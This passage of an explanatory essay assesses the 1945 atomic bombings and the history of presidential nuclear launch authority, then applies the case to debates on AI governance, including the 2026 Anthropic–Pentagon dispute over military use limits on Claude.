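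Sagan and Sinclair's figures do not quite show that most Americans still support the 1945 attacks, as they conclude, because they reach a majority only by adding people who preferred conventional bombing. The follow-up questions they describe were also one-sided, reminding opponents of the bomb that Japan had not surrendered but not reminding its supporters of the children in the city or the coming Soviet attack. The survey does show that much of the opposition is shallow. Some of it had little to do with the victims, since about 16 per cent gave isolationist reasons, such as that America should stay out of other countries' business.

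### The Smithsonian and the historians

In 1994 the National Air and Space Museum, part of the government-funded Smithsonian Institution, was preparing to display the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, for the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing. The curators' script covered the decision to use the bomb, historians' disputes about that decision and the suffering on the ground. The Air Force Association, a veterans' and lobbying group, attacked the script as unfair to Americans. The criticism had some basis, because an early draft said that for most Americans the war against Japan was a war of vengeance, and that most Japanese saw it as a defence of their culture against Western imperialism.

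The curators revised the text several times. In September the Senate passed a resolution condemning the text as revisionist and offensive to veterans. The final dispute was over the estimate of invasion casualties, which the museum's director lowered after a discussion with Bernstein. In January 1995 the Smithsonian cancelled the exhibition. The director resigned, and that summer the Smithsonian displayed part of the aircraft with very little about the bombing.

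Veterans were entitled to object to a public museum's account of what they had done. But Congress had never examined the decision to bomb Hiroshima, and it took its first position on the subject in order to stop a museum from raising questions that historians had been discussing in print for thirty years.

Specialists judge the bombings more harshly than the public does. The diplomatic historians whom Lindsay surveyed for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, placed both bombings among the country's fifteen worst foreign policy decisions. The ranking does not show how many of them thought the attacks immoral rather than unwise. They ranked the bombing of Nagasaki as the worse of the two, even though Truman made no separate decision to bomb it.

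### Voters and Congress

Voters could have removed Truman in November 1948, and almost everyone expected them to. He beat Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York, by 303 electoral votes to 189, with just under half the popular vote. The result is poor evidence of what Americans thought about Hiroshima, because no major candidate made an issue of it. The most likely critic was Henry Wallace, who ran as a Progressive on a platform of peace with the Soviet Union. But he had belonged to the group that set policy for the atomic bomb project under Roosevelt, and he won only 2.4 per cent of the vote.

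Congress had the power to investigate the bombings but did not use it. It did investigate the failure to foresee Pearl Harbor, through a joint committee that spent months on the subject and published 39 volumes of hearings. Senators questioned Groves and others about atomic energy in 1945 and 1946, but they were preparing a law to control it in future. Republicans won both houses in 1946 and had good reason to embarrass Truman, but most of them approved of the bombings. Congress had also paid for the bomb, and a few of its leaders had known what the money was for.

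The Strategic Bombing Survey, which Truman asked to study the air war against Japan, was the nearest thing to an official review. It concluded that Japan would have surrendered without the bombs. That conclusion is open to serious doubt, but it came from the government's own investigators, and no committee called on Truman or Stimson to answer it. Stimson and Groves received the Distinguished Service Medal in September 1945. Oxford gave Truman his honorary degree despite Anscombe's protest.

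### War crimes trials

No prosecutor charged any American over the bombings. The tribunal that tried Japan's leaders in Tokyo from 1946 to 1948 had authority only over the defeated side. Defence lawyers tried unsuccessfully to raise the atomic attacks. Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, wrote in his dissent that the decision to use the bomb was the nearest thing in the Pacific war to the criminal orders of the Nazi leaders. The tribunal did not punish Japanese commanders for bombing Chinese cities either, partly because the Allies had bombed cities on a larger scale. Robert McNamara, who worked for LeMay during the war, recalled him saying that they would have been prosecuted as war criminals if they had lost.

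### The Shimoda case

The Tokyo District Court is the only court that has ruled on whether the attacks were legal. Five survivors sued the Japanese government there in 1955. The case is named after one of them, Ryuichi Shimoda, who had lost four daughters and a son at Hiroshima. The plaintiffs could not realistically sue the United States, because Japan had given up its citizens' war claims in the 1951 peace treaty. They argued that the bombings were illegal and had entitled them to damages from the United States, and that Japan owed them compensation for giving up that right. Japan's lawyers denied that the bombings were clearly illegal, although Japan had protested in August 1945 that the bomb broke international law.

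The court gave judgment on 7 December 1963, the anniversary of Pearl Harbor. No treaty dealt specifically with bombing from the air, so the judges relied on the Hague Conventions of 1907, which governed war on land and naval bombardment, and on draft rules for air warfare from 1922–23 that never came into force. They reasoned as follows:

1. An army may bombard a "defended" city without separating military from civilian targets, but only if that city is resisting occupation by troops nearby.
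2. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had soldiers and anti-aircraft guns but were far from any land battle, so they counted as undefended.
3. In an undefended city, attackers may aim only at military objectives, though some incidental harm to civilians is lawful.
4. An atomic bomb destroys so much that dropping one on such a city amounts to indiscriminate bombardment, even if the crew aims at a military objective.

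The bombings were therefore illegal under the law of 1945, but the survivors lost their case. The judges held that individuals could not claim damages under international law, and that sovereign immunity, the rule that protects states from ordinary lawsuits, blocked a claim under domestic law. Because the plaintiffs had never had a right to compensation, Japan had not signed away any such right.

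The ruling carries limited weight. It came from a lower court in the country that had suffered the attacks, the United States took no part, and the judges could have dismissed the claim without deciding whether the bombings were legal. A serious argument against the ruling is that customary law depends on what states do and accept as law, and by 1945 Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States had all bombed cities. But the Hague rules of 1907 forbade attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", words the delegates added with aircraft in mind, and in 1938 the League of Nations unanimously declared the intentional bombing of civilians illegal. The case that the bombings broke the law of their time is respectable but unsettled, because widespread violations may show that a rule has lapsed or only that states were breaking it.

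### Whether such an attack would be illegal today

The law is much clearer now than in 1945. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main modern treaty on protecting civilians in war, forbids directing attacks at civilians. It also forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them, and treating several separate military targets in a city as a single target. The Target Committee's plan to aim a bomb at the centre of a city for the greatest psychological effect would be hard to reconcile with any of these rules.

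Katherine McKinney, Sagan and Allen Weiner argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2020 that an attack like Hiroshima would now be illegal on three grounds. It would fail to distinguish civilians from military targets, cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and neglect precautions that could spare lives. A defender might contest the second ground by arguing that ending a terrible war outweighs almost any harm. Lawyers disagree about whether so broad an aim counts as a military advantage. Even if it does, the first objection would remain, because no military advantage makes it lawful to attack civilians deliberately.

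The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and it maintains that the treaty's new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. It accepts that the older principles of distinction and proportionality apply to them, and it said in guidance published in 2013 that it would not intentionally target civilians. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. That possible exception is close to Walzer's supreme emergency. The United States was not in such danger in August 1945.

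The International Criminal Court might have jurisdiction. Japan joined it in 2007, and the court claims authority over war crimes committed on its members' territory, whoever commits them. The United States is not a member and rejects that claim.

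## How presidential control of nuclear weapons developed after 1945

Truman's order of 10 August 1945 stopped the atomic attacks on Japan but did not cover any later war. For the next three years, no law or written policy reserved the use of atomic bombs to the president. Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning the air force's new atomic strike force, wrote only that someone at a very high level, "probably" the president, would choose the targets and times. The rule that only a president may order a nuclear attack grew out of an argument about who should keep the bombs.

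### The Atomic Energy Act

The War Department's first bill on atomic energy, in October 1945, would have let serving officers sit on the commission that was to run the programme. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and Truman came to support a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. The resulting Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the factories, the research and the weapons to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president could direct the commission to supply the military with bombs for any purpose he judged "necessary in the interest of national defense".

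That clause is about handing over bombs, and the Act did not specify who could order an attack. But as *The President and the Bomb* points out, the military could not use weapons it did not have. The bombs had no locks in those years, so anyone who held one could set it off. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study, puts the stockpile at only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947.

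### The custody dispute

The armed forces wanted the bombs back, and events in 1948 seemed to strengthen their case. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June. In May Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, asked the National Security Council, the president's committee on defence and foreign policy, to settle who could authorise atomic attacks. One possibility he raised was that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might authorise them "on their own initiative". On 15 July Truman told James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, that he did not intend to let "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop a bomb.

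Forrestal made his formal request at the White House on 21 July. Wellerstein (2025) describes the meeting using the diary of David Lilienthal, who chaired the commission. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that troops needed to handle a weapon before using it in combat. He added that the military could disperse the bombs for quicker use and help improve their design. Lilienthal replied that the real issue was civilian control. Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, then compared the bomb to goods that a company improves by listening to its salesmen.

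Truman, who had told the country three years earlier that Hiroshima was a military base, answered that "this isn't a military weapon", because its use was "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Royall complained that spending 98 per cent of the money for atomic energy on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the commission would keep the bombs.

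The National Security Council answered Royall's question in September with a secret paper, NSC-30, the first document to give "the Chief Executive" the power to decide whether to use atomic weapons in war. The paper recommended against deciding in advance whether, when or in what circumstances to use them. Its drafters feared that any sign of hesitation would tempt the Soviet Union to attack. They also advised against a public debate about using the weapons, because it might present Americans with "a moral question of vital security significance" before they understood the danger.

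George Allen, an assistant secretary of state, doubted that the president would be as free as the paper implied. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)*, Allen (1948) warned that public opinion "might force the use of atomic weapons" even if the president was reluctant, because voters would not accept American deaths that a shorter war could prevent.

### Korea and MacArthur

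On 30 November 1950, as Chinese troops drove American forces back in Korea, Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb was under "active consideration". The White House hurriedly said that "by law" only the president could authorise it, although no such law existed. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington to ask for a written promise of consultation. The Americans had needed Britain's consent to use the bomb in 1945, but Truman would now state only a "desire" to keep Attlee informed.

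General MacArthur, who commanded the forces in Korea, wanted to extend the war to China and repeatedly challenged Truman's policy in public. Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951. That month Truman also approved the transfer of nine complete atomic weapons to the military, which moved them to Guam. Wellerstein believes there was an unspoken bargain. According to Ross's account of Wellerstein's book, Truman gave the armed forces some of what they wanted so that he could remove a popular general, while making clear that they answered to civilians. The timing fits, but an unspoken bargain leaves little evidence, and fear of a wider war in Asia could also explain the transfer.

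In September 1952 Truman approved broader terms, under which the Defense Department would keep the weapons stored overseas and some of those at home. The president would give any order to use them to the Secretary of Defense, who would transmit it but could not veto it.

### How much Truman's control achieved

Wellerstein argues that Truman's control of the bomb helped prevent another atomic attack during his presidency and establish a norm against using nuclear weapons. He thinks Truman may have been "the most important anti-nuclear president of the twentieth century". Wellerstein's best evidence is the Korean War, which killed more than 30,000 Americans. Truman did not use the bomb in that war, despite the pressure that Allen had predicted.

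The National Security Archive (2020) credits Truman with the system of presidential control, but also notes that the stockpile reached 720 bombs in his last year in office and that he decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. He never ruled out using nuclear weapons. In September 1948 he told military leaders that he prayed he would not have to make such a decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary. In Korea, his commanders had their own reasons for not using atomic bombs, including a lack of suitable targets and a wish to save the bombs for a war with the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb in 1949.

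The presidency of Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, also poses a problem for Wellerstein's argument. Eisenhower gave the military custody of about 90 per cent of a stockpile of more than 18,000 weapons, and nobody used one. Civilian custody was therefore not essential to preventing nuclear use, at least once the Soviet Union could retaliate. Truman's clearest contribution was to make nuclear use a separate decision that needed a president's order. The 1945 strike directive had allowed the military to drop the second bomb without a new decision by anyone in Washington.

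### From restraint to speed

Eisenhower kept the rule but delegated some of the power in advance, a practice called predelegation. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959 certain commanders could also respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. The public learned little about this until documents came out in the 1990s. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence that U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) called predelegation one of the Cold War's deepest secrets.

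From 1957 to 1968, standing instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which had attacked, if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, by then national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Lyndon Johnson scaled back the instructions in 1968, and later presidents withdrew the rest. Submarine crews were technically able to launch without outside codes until 1997.

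For much of the Cold War, the authority to use nuclear weapons came from the president, but others could fire them. Better communications and electronic locks eventually gave the president sole control in practice. Truman had wanted presidential control to make nuclear use harder, but by then his successors wanted it to let a president retaliate before Soviet missiles landed.

### How an order would work today

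Sole authority means that the president may order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, treats this power as inherent in the role of commander in chief. Knight-Boyle traces it mostly to policy and tradition. Her account fits the history better because Truman's officials relied on custody of the weapons and on a law that did not exist, and the constitutional argument came later.

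An order would go through these steps:

1. The president confers with whichever advisers he can reach, or chooses to consult, and picks a prepared attack option from a briefcase that a military aide carries. He can also ask for a new one.
2. He reads out a code from a card to prove his identity to a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon.
3. The centre sends the launch crews a coded message of about 150 characters, which could take as little as a minute.
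4. The crews check the message against codes in their safes and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave within about two minutes of the order, and submarine missiles within about fifteen. Nobody can recall them.

The president would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond if missiles were already on their way to the United States, but would face no such deadline if he started the process himself. Most of the chances to stop a reckless order depend on that extra time.

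### Who could refuse

American officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, the headquarters for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if he had received an unexplained order, he would have asked what was happening and why. He found it implausible that senior officers would simply carry out an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible.

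Launch crews cannot judge whether a launch order is lawful, because they would not know why the president had given it, and they are trained to presume that it is. The *Enola Gay*'s crew at least knew that they were aiming at the middle of a city. A few missile officers could not stop a launch by refusing, because five two-person crews control each squadron of fifty missiles and any two crews can fire them.

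Senior officials have twice tried to add an informal check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch, though neither had a legal veto. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, was worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour and told officers to come to him or to Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, if Nixon ordered a launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the command system to call him if President Donald Trump gave such an order. Milley's instruction relied on a general to restrain the president, although Truman had established presidential control to keep the decision away from generals.

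Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about "the president being erratic in a war" than about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day. A strike is easier to defend as legal in wartime. Weaver suggests that an attack killing 7 million Russian civilians could be proportionate if officials could show that it would save 170 million Americans. This is Stimson's least-evil argument with larger numbers, and it omits the separate rule against deliberately attacking civilians.

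The American war with Iran in 2026 made these worries urgent. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argued that Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead to unwise nuclear use. In late October more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). Days later the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson warned that Trump might consider one, as Common Dreams' *To Avoid 'Unconscionable Horror,' Trump Called to 'Unequivocally Rule Out' Nuclear Attack* (2026) reported. These warnings do not show that Trump was planning a nuclear attack.

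Congress had already tried to end the war in June, when the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to withdraw American troops. But the resolution did not have the force of law, and the fighting continued (The Steady State and Curlee, *Hold Fast*, 2026).

### Proposals in Congress

The best-known proposal is H.R. 669, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, which Representative Ted Lieu and sixteen co-sponsors introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2025. It would forbid spending federal money on a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised that strike. Senator Edward Markey introduced a matching bill, S. 192.

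Representative Scott Peters proposed a milder check that May. The *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require the Secretary of Defense to certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was valid and legal. The leaders would have no vote. In 2017, national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman had suggested that the Attorney General certify legality as well.

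| Proposal | Needed for a first strike | Main exceptions | If it had applied in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 669 and S. 192 | A declaration of war that expressly authorises the strike | A confirmed nuclear strike on the United States or its allies | Truman would have needed another vote in Congress |
| Peters | A certificate from the Secretary of Defense | A declared war, a nuclear attack, or missiles detected on their way | No certificate, because Congress had declared war |
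| Betts and Waxman | Certificates from the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General | An enemy attack | Two members of Truman's cabinet would have had to approve |

H.R. 669 is stricter than it first appears. It permits retaliation only after officials confirm that a nuclear strike has taken place, so it seems to ban launching while enemy missiles are still in the air. Peters would allow such a launch. If H.R. 669 had been law in 1945, it would have forced Truman to tell Congress about the bomb before using it, which might have ended the secrecy that kept almost everyone from questioning the plan. Supporters of the bombings could fairly reply that telling Congress might also have warned Japan or delayed the attack.

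Neither H.R. 669 nor S. 192 has become law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 669 (119th) Bill Overview*, a tracking page, listed the House bill as still in committee in July 2026, and both bills will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027. A president would probably veto such a bill and might claim it violated his powers as commander in chief.

### Whether to require a second approver

The president alone can order the launch of hundreds of nuclear missiles, although two officers must turn keys to launch even one. Supporters of requiring a second person to approve the order want the same protection there, so that one person's illness, rage or misunderstanding could not start a nuclear war. In a 2023 poll that Knight-Boyle cites, 61 per cent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. There is also a philosophical argument that no single person should hold such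 power.

Knight-Boyle nonetheless thinks proposals for a second approver fail. They would let an unelected official veto an elected president's decision, which she considers undemocratic and probably unconstitutional. If the president had appointed that official, the check might be worthless. If the official were dead, unreachable or opposed to the order, the country might be unable to respond to an attack.

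Her last objection is strong for retaliation but much weaker for a first strike, when there is usually time to find a substitute. Giving the role to the vice president or the Speaker of the House would answer the complaint about unelected officials, and the president cannot dismiss either of them. It would not solve the constitutional problem, which no court has settled. The hardest practical problem may be distinguishing a first strike from a defensive one, because a president who believed an attack was imminent would call his strike defensive.

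Requiring a second official to approve a nuclear attack would not necessarily have saved Hiroshima. Stimson had approved the plan beforehand and would almost certainly have consented. The requirement guards against a president acting alone, but it offers little protection when everyone near him shares the same assumption.

### Other nuclear states

Other governments divide the power differently, though most keep the details secret. Britain and France come closest to the American system. The British prime minister alone can authorise nuclear use, though the order passes through the military, and the French president has the same power. The Soviet Union gave the authority to its Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In Russia the president decides, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, and outsiders disagree about whether he needs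 their cooperation.

In China, the Communist Party's top leaders and its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, have authority over nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have formal councils led by their prime ministers, although Pakistan's army has great influence over the country's weapons. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un complete control and provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system.

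Shared authority is therefore workable, but a committee is a real check on a leader only if its members can say no without risking dismissal or imprisonment.

### Keeping humans in control

Artificial intelligence has raised the question of whether a person will make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The statement creates no penalty, and a 2023 bill to ban federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches did not pass.

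In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement was a political statement with no means of inspection. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with it. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

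These commitments cover the decision more fully than the information behind it. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a June 2026 article in The New Republic, argues that the neglected danger is AI that predicts enemy launches and picks out missiles to destroy before they are launched. A president could keep complete control of the order while relying on a machine's forecast that he had no time to check. Truman relied only on people, and the telegram he received at Potsdam still left out one of the two bombs that would be ready in early August.

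## How the case is used in arguments about artificial intelligence

Some writers on artificial intelligence cite Truman to argue that elected leaders should control a dangerous technology. Others cite Oppenheimer and his colleagues to argue that the people who build such a technology share responsibility for what it does. The question of who should decide became urgent in February 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, drop two limits on how the armed forces could use them.

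### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

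Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made possible new kinds of monitoring that existing law did not address.

On 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company.

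### The argument for elected control

Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and the leaders he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the future of the armed forces.

Neither man mentioned Truman, so any comparison with 1945 is between the structures of the two situations, which mostly differ. Truman commanded a weapon that the government owned, and no company could withhold it from him.

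Palmer Luckey, the founder of the military contractor Anduril, made a fuller version of the argument, which the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) set out before criticising it. Luckey asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He pointed out that even a harmless-sounding condition, such as a ban on targeting innocent civilians, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting. If a supplier has a say in those decisions, it is helping to make government policy. Officials called Hiroshima a military base, which shows how broadly a government can interpret such terms.

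The America First Policy Institute, a research group aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer said that a company may decline the government's business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The brief argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. For example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Commanders have good reason to reject such an arrangement.

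### The argument for a supplier's right to refuse

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He claimed only that Anthropic could choose what to sell, and he repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told an appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs.

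Wiblin accepted that the Pentagon might reasonably prefer a less demanding supplier, but he thought Luckey had confused two meanings of believing in democracy. He argued that citizens in a democracy let elected leaders run the government but can refuse to work on projects those leaders want, whereas undemocratic governments do not let people refuse. He added that a careful defence secretary might welcome contractual limits because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor.

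Wiblin also cited a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies restricting military use as said the military should use AI however it wants. The poll weakens Hegseth's claim to speak for the people on this point, but it does not give Anthropic a mandate, since voters normally limit the military through Congress rather than a company's terms of service.

Some critics called people like Wiblin hypocrites because they had long asked for more government control of AI. He replied that people can judge both who makes a decision and what that person decides. Many critics of Hiroshima do the same when they accept Truman's right to decide but condemn what he allowed.

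The government's right to decide how it fights does not by itself oblige anyone outside the chain of command to help. Civilian physicists at Los Alamos could leave, as Joseph Rotblat did. But a refusal to help is more like a veto when nobody else can do the work. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, argued that if AI is as powerful as Amodei says, a company that builds it could come to rival the state, and no government will tolerate that. Wiblin answered that this may predict what governments will do, but it doesn't show that they would be right to do it. He also noted that a government with that fear would presumably regulate the whole industry instead of punishing one company. In February Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal could not have stopped the military from using AI.

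### The rulings so far

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the company temporary protection that month. On 27 August the same court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond before penalising it. By then the Pentagon had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a war, and said instead that it could not trust the company. The court accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

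Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's decision, and that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling "a resounding victory for military readiness". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court upheld the decision on 25 September, with one of three judges dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

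The judges were deciding whether particular laws allowed the government to penalise or exclude Anthropic. Neither court ordered the company to sell Claude without conditions or decided who should set the moral limits on military AI.

### If a company had owned the bomb

In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the dispute directly with Truman's position. He asked readers to imagine that they are Truman in 1945 and that Oppenheimer runs a private company that has just tested an atomic bomb. In his scenario, Oppenheimer offers to demonstrate the bomb to Japanese observers in an uninhabited place, but will not allow its use on cities. Each bomb he supplies will have a switch that disarms it near a population centre. The company will keep its own bombs and can turn the switch off.

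Torenberg admitted that the right response was not obvious and that the American government would not always be the most responsible owner of a new invention. But he thought that people who object to the government's demands must explain why somebody else should have that power. It is fair to ask this of anyone who would let a company keep a private arsenal, because voters could not remove its directors.

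The imaginary company differs from Anthropic in important ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its contract. Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has it. In Torenberg's scenario, the president also has only one possible supplier.

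The Quebec Agreement had made use of the bomb conditional on Britain's consent, although Torenberg writes that people simply assume the American government would control it. It was therefore conceivable for a partner in the work to impose a condition, though Britain was an allied democracy and not a business.

The imaginary Oppenheimer's demands closely resemble the Franck Report's proposal for a demonstration. Someone who thinks the bombing of Hiroshima was murder could conclude that the company was right about the cities even if the decision was not its to make. Torenberg's story is therefore a good test of who should hold power, but it is not evidence that an elected government would use that power well.

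### Company heads and sole authority

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) questioned the power of AI companies by comparing the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons with the power of Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Each decides whether to release models that could eventually contribute to harming millions of people.

Gibbons distinguished between the two powers. Nuclear missiles could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from AI would come later, when other people used a released model to develop biological weapons or attack infrastructure, for example. She quoted two experts who argued that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of such a capable technology. She found the comparison useful mainly for showing the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

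Comparing the head of an AI company to Truman overstates the executive's power in one way, because an executive cannot order soldiers to kill anyone. But an executive faces less public accountability than a president, since he answers to a board and investors instead of voters. A president who decides against a nuclear attack prevents his country from making one, but a company that holds back a dangerous model cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar one.

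Another possibility is to give neither presidents nor executives the final word. Scientific American's opinion article *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* called on Congress to pass broad rules and argued that decisions about AI should centre on the communities most exposed to harm from it. This proposal addresses a gap in the 1945 decision, since nobody in Washington represented the people of Hiroshima. But foreigners still cannot vote for Congress, so their protection would depend on whether it chose to consider them.

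### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of powerful technologies, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The review does not name Truman. Most of the research it describes is about how scientists and governments tried to control nuclear technology before and after Hiroshima, and has little to do with the decision to use the bomb. However, one of the works, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), has a section on how the Americans decided whether and how to use the bomb on Japan.

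Critics of the analogy point out that nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose, while AI is useful throughout the economy. AI is also software, which is harder to detect and monitor than uranium, and private companies dominate its development. Hatz replied that a comparison between two very different things can still supply concepts, help people avoid repeating policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing.

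One of her examples is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. Researchers concluded that the Soviets saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would probably reject an AI agreement that did the same. The warning is sensible, but it comes from a single case. Hatz acknowledged that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise.

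The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objected that people facing an uncertain future tend to choose analogies with reassuring endings. In the usual telling, for instance, governments managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. Arguments that start from Hiroshima are less open to this objection, because the people who lived there were not protected from the bomb.

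### What the builders owe

Christopher Nolan, who directed the film *Oppenheimer*, has said that AI researchers call the present an "Oppenheimer moment". *Quote of the day by The Odyssey director Chris Nolan* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured the remark in July. Michael Posner's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* also compares today's researchers with the worried scientists of the Manhattan Project.

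*Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams on 4 December 2026, used the comparison to argue that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and therefore "a profound moral and political responsibility".

The history supports the claim about responsibility better than the claim about influence. The scientists had the most influence when they offered officials something the officials wanted. Szilard helped persuade Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously in 1939, but he could not get a petition to Truman in 1945. The Scientific Panel influenced the Interim Committee, but it advised using the bomb, and it said it had no special competence in political and military matters.

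In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asked why people keep working on superintelligent AI if they believe it might destroy civilisation. He looked for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and found that the physicists' reasons sounded "eerily similar" to those of today's developers. He concluded that if such AI is possible, somebody will very probably build it. That prediction may be right, but it does not excuse the people who help. Rotblat ended his own part in building the bomb when he left, though his departure did not noticeably slow the work.

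AI developers who object today have an advantage over the Chicago scientists because they can object publicly. Amodei could publish his reasons for refusing the Pentagon, and the public could argue about them. Wartime secrecy kept the Franck Report and Szilard's petition from the public until after the bombs were dropped.

### Testing the analogy

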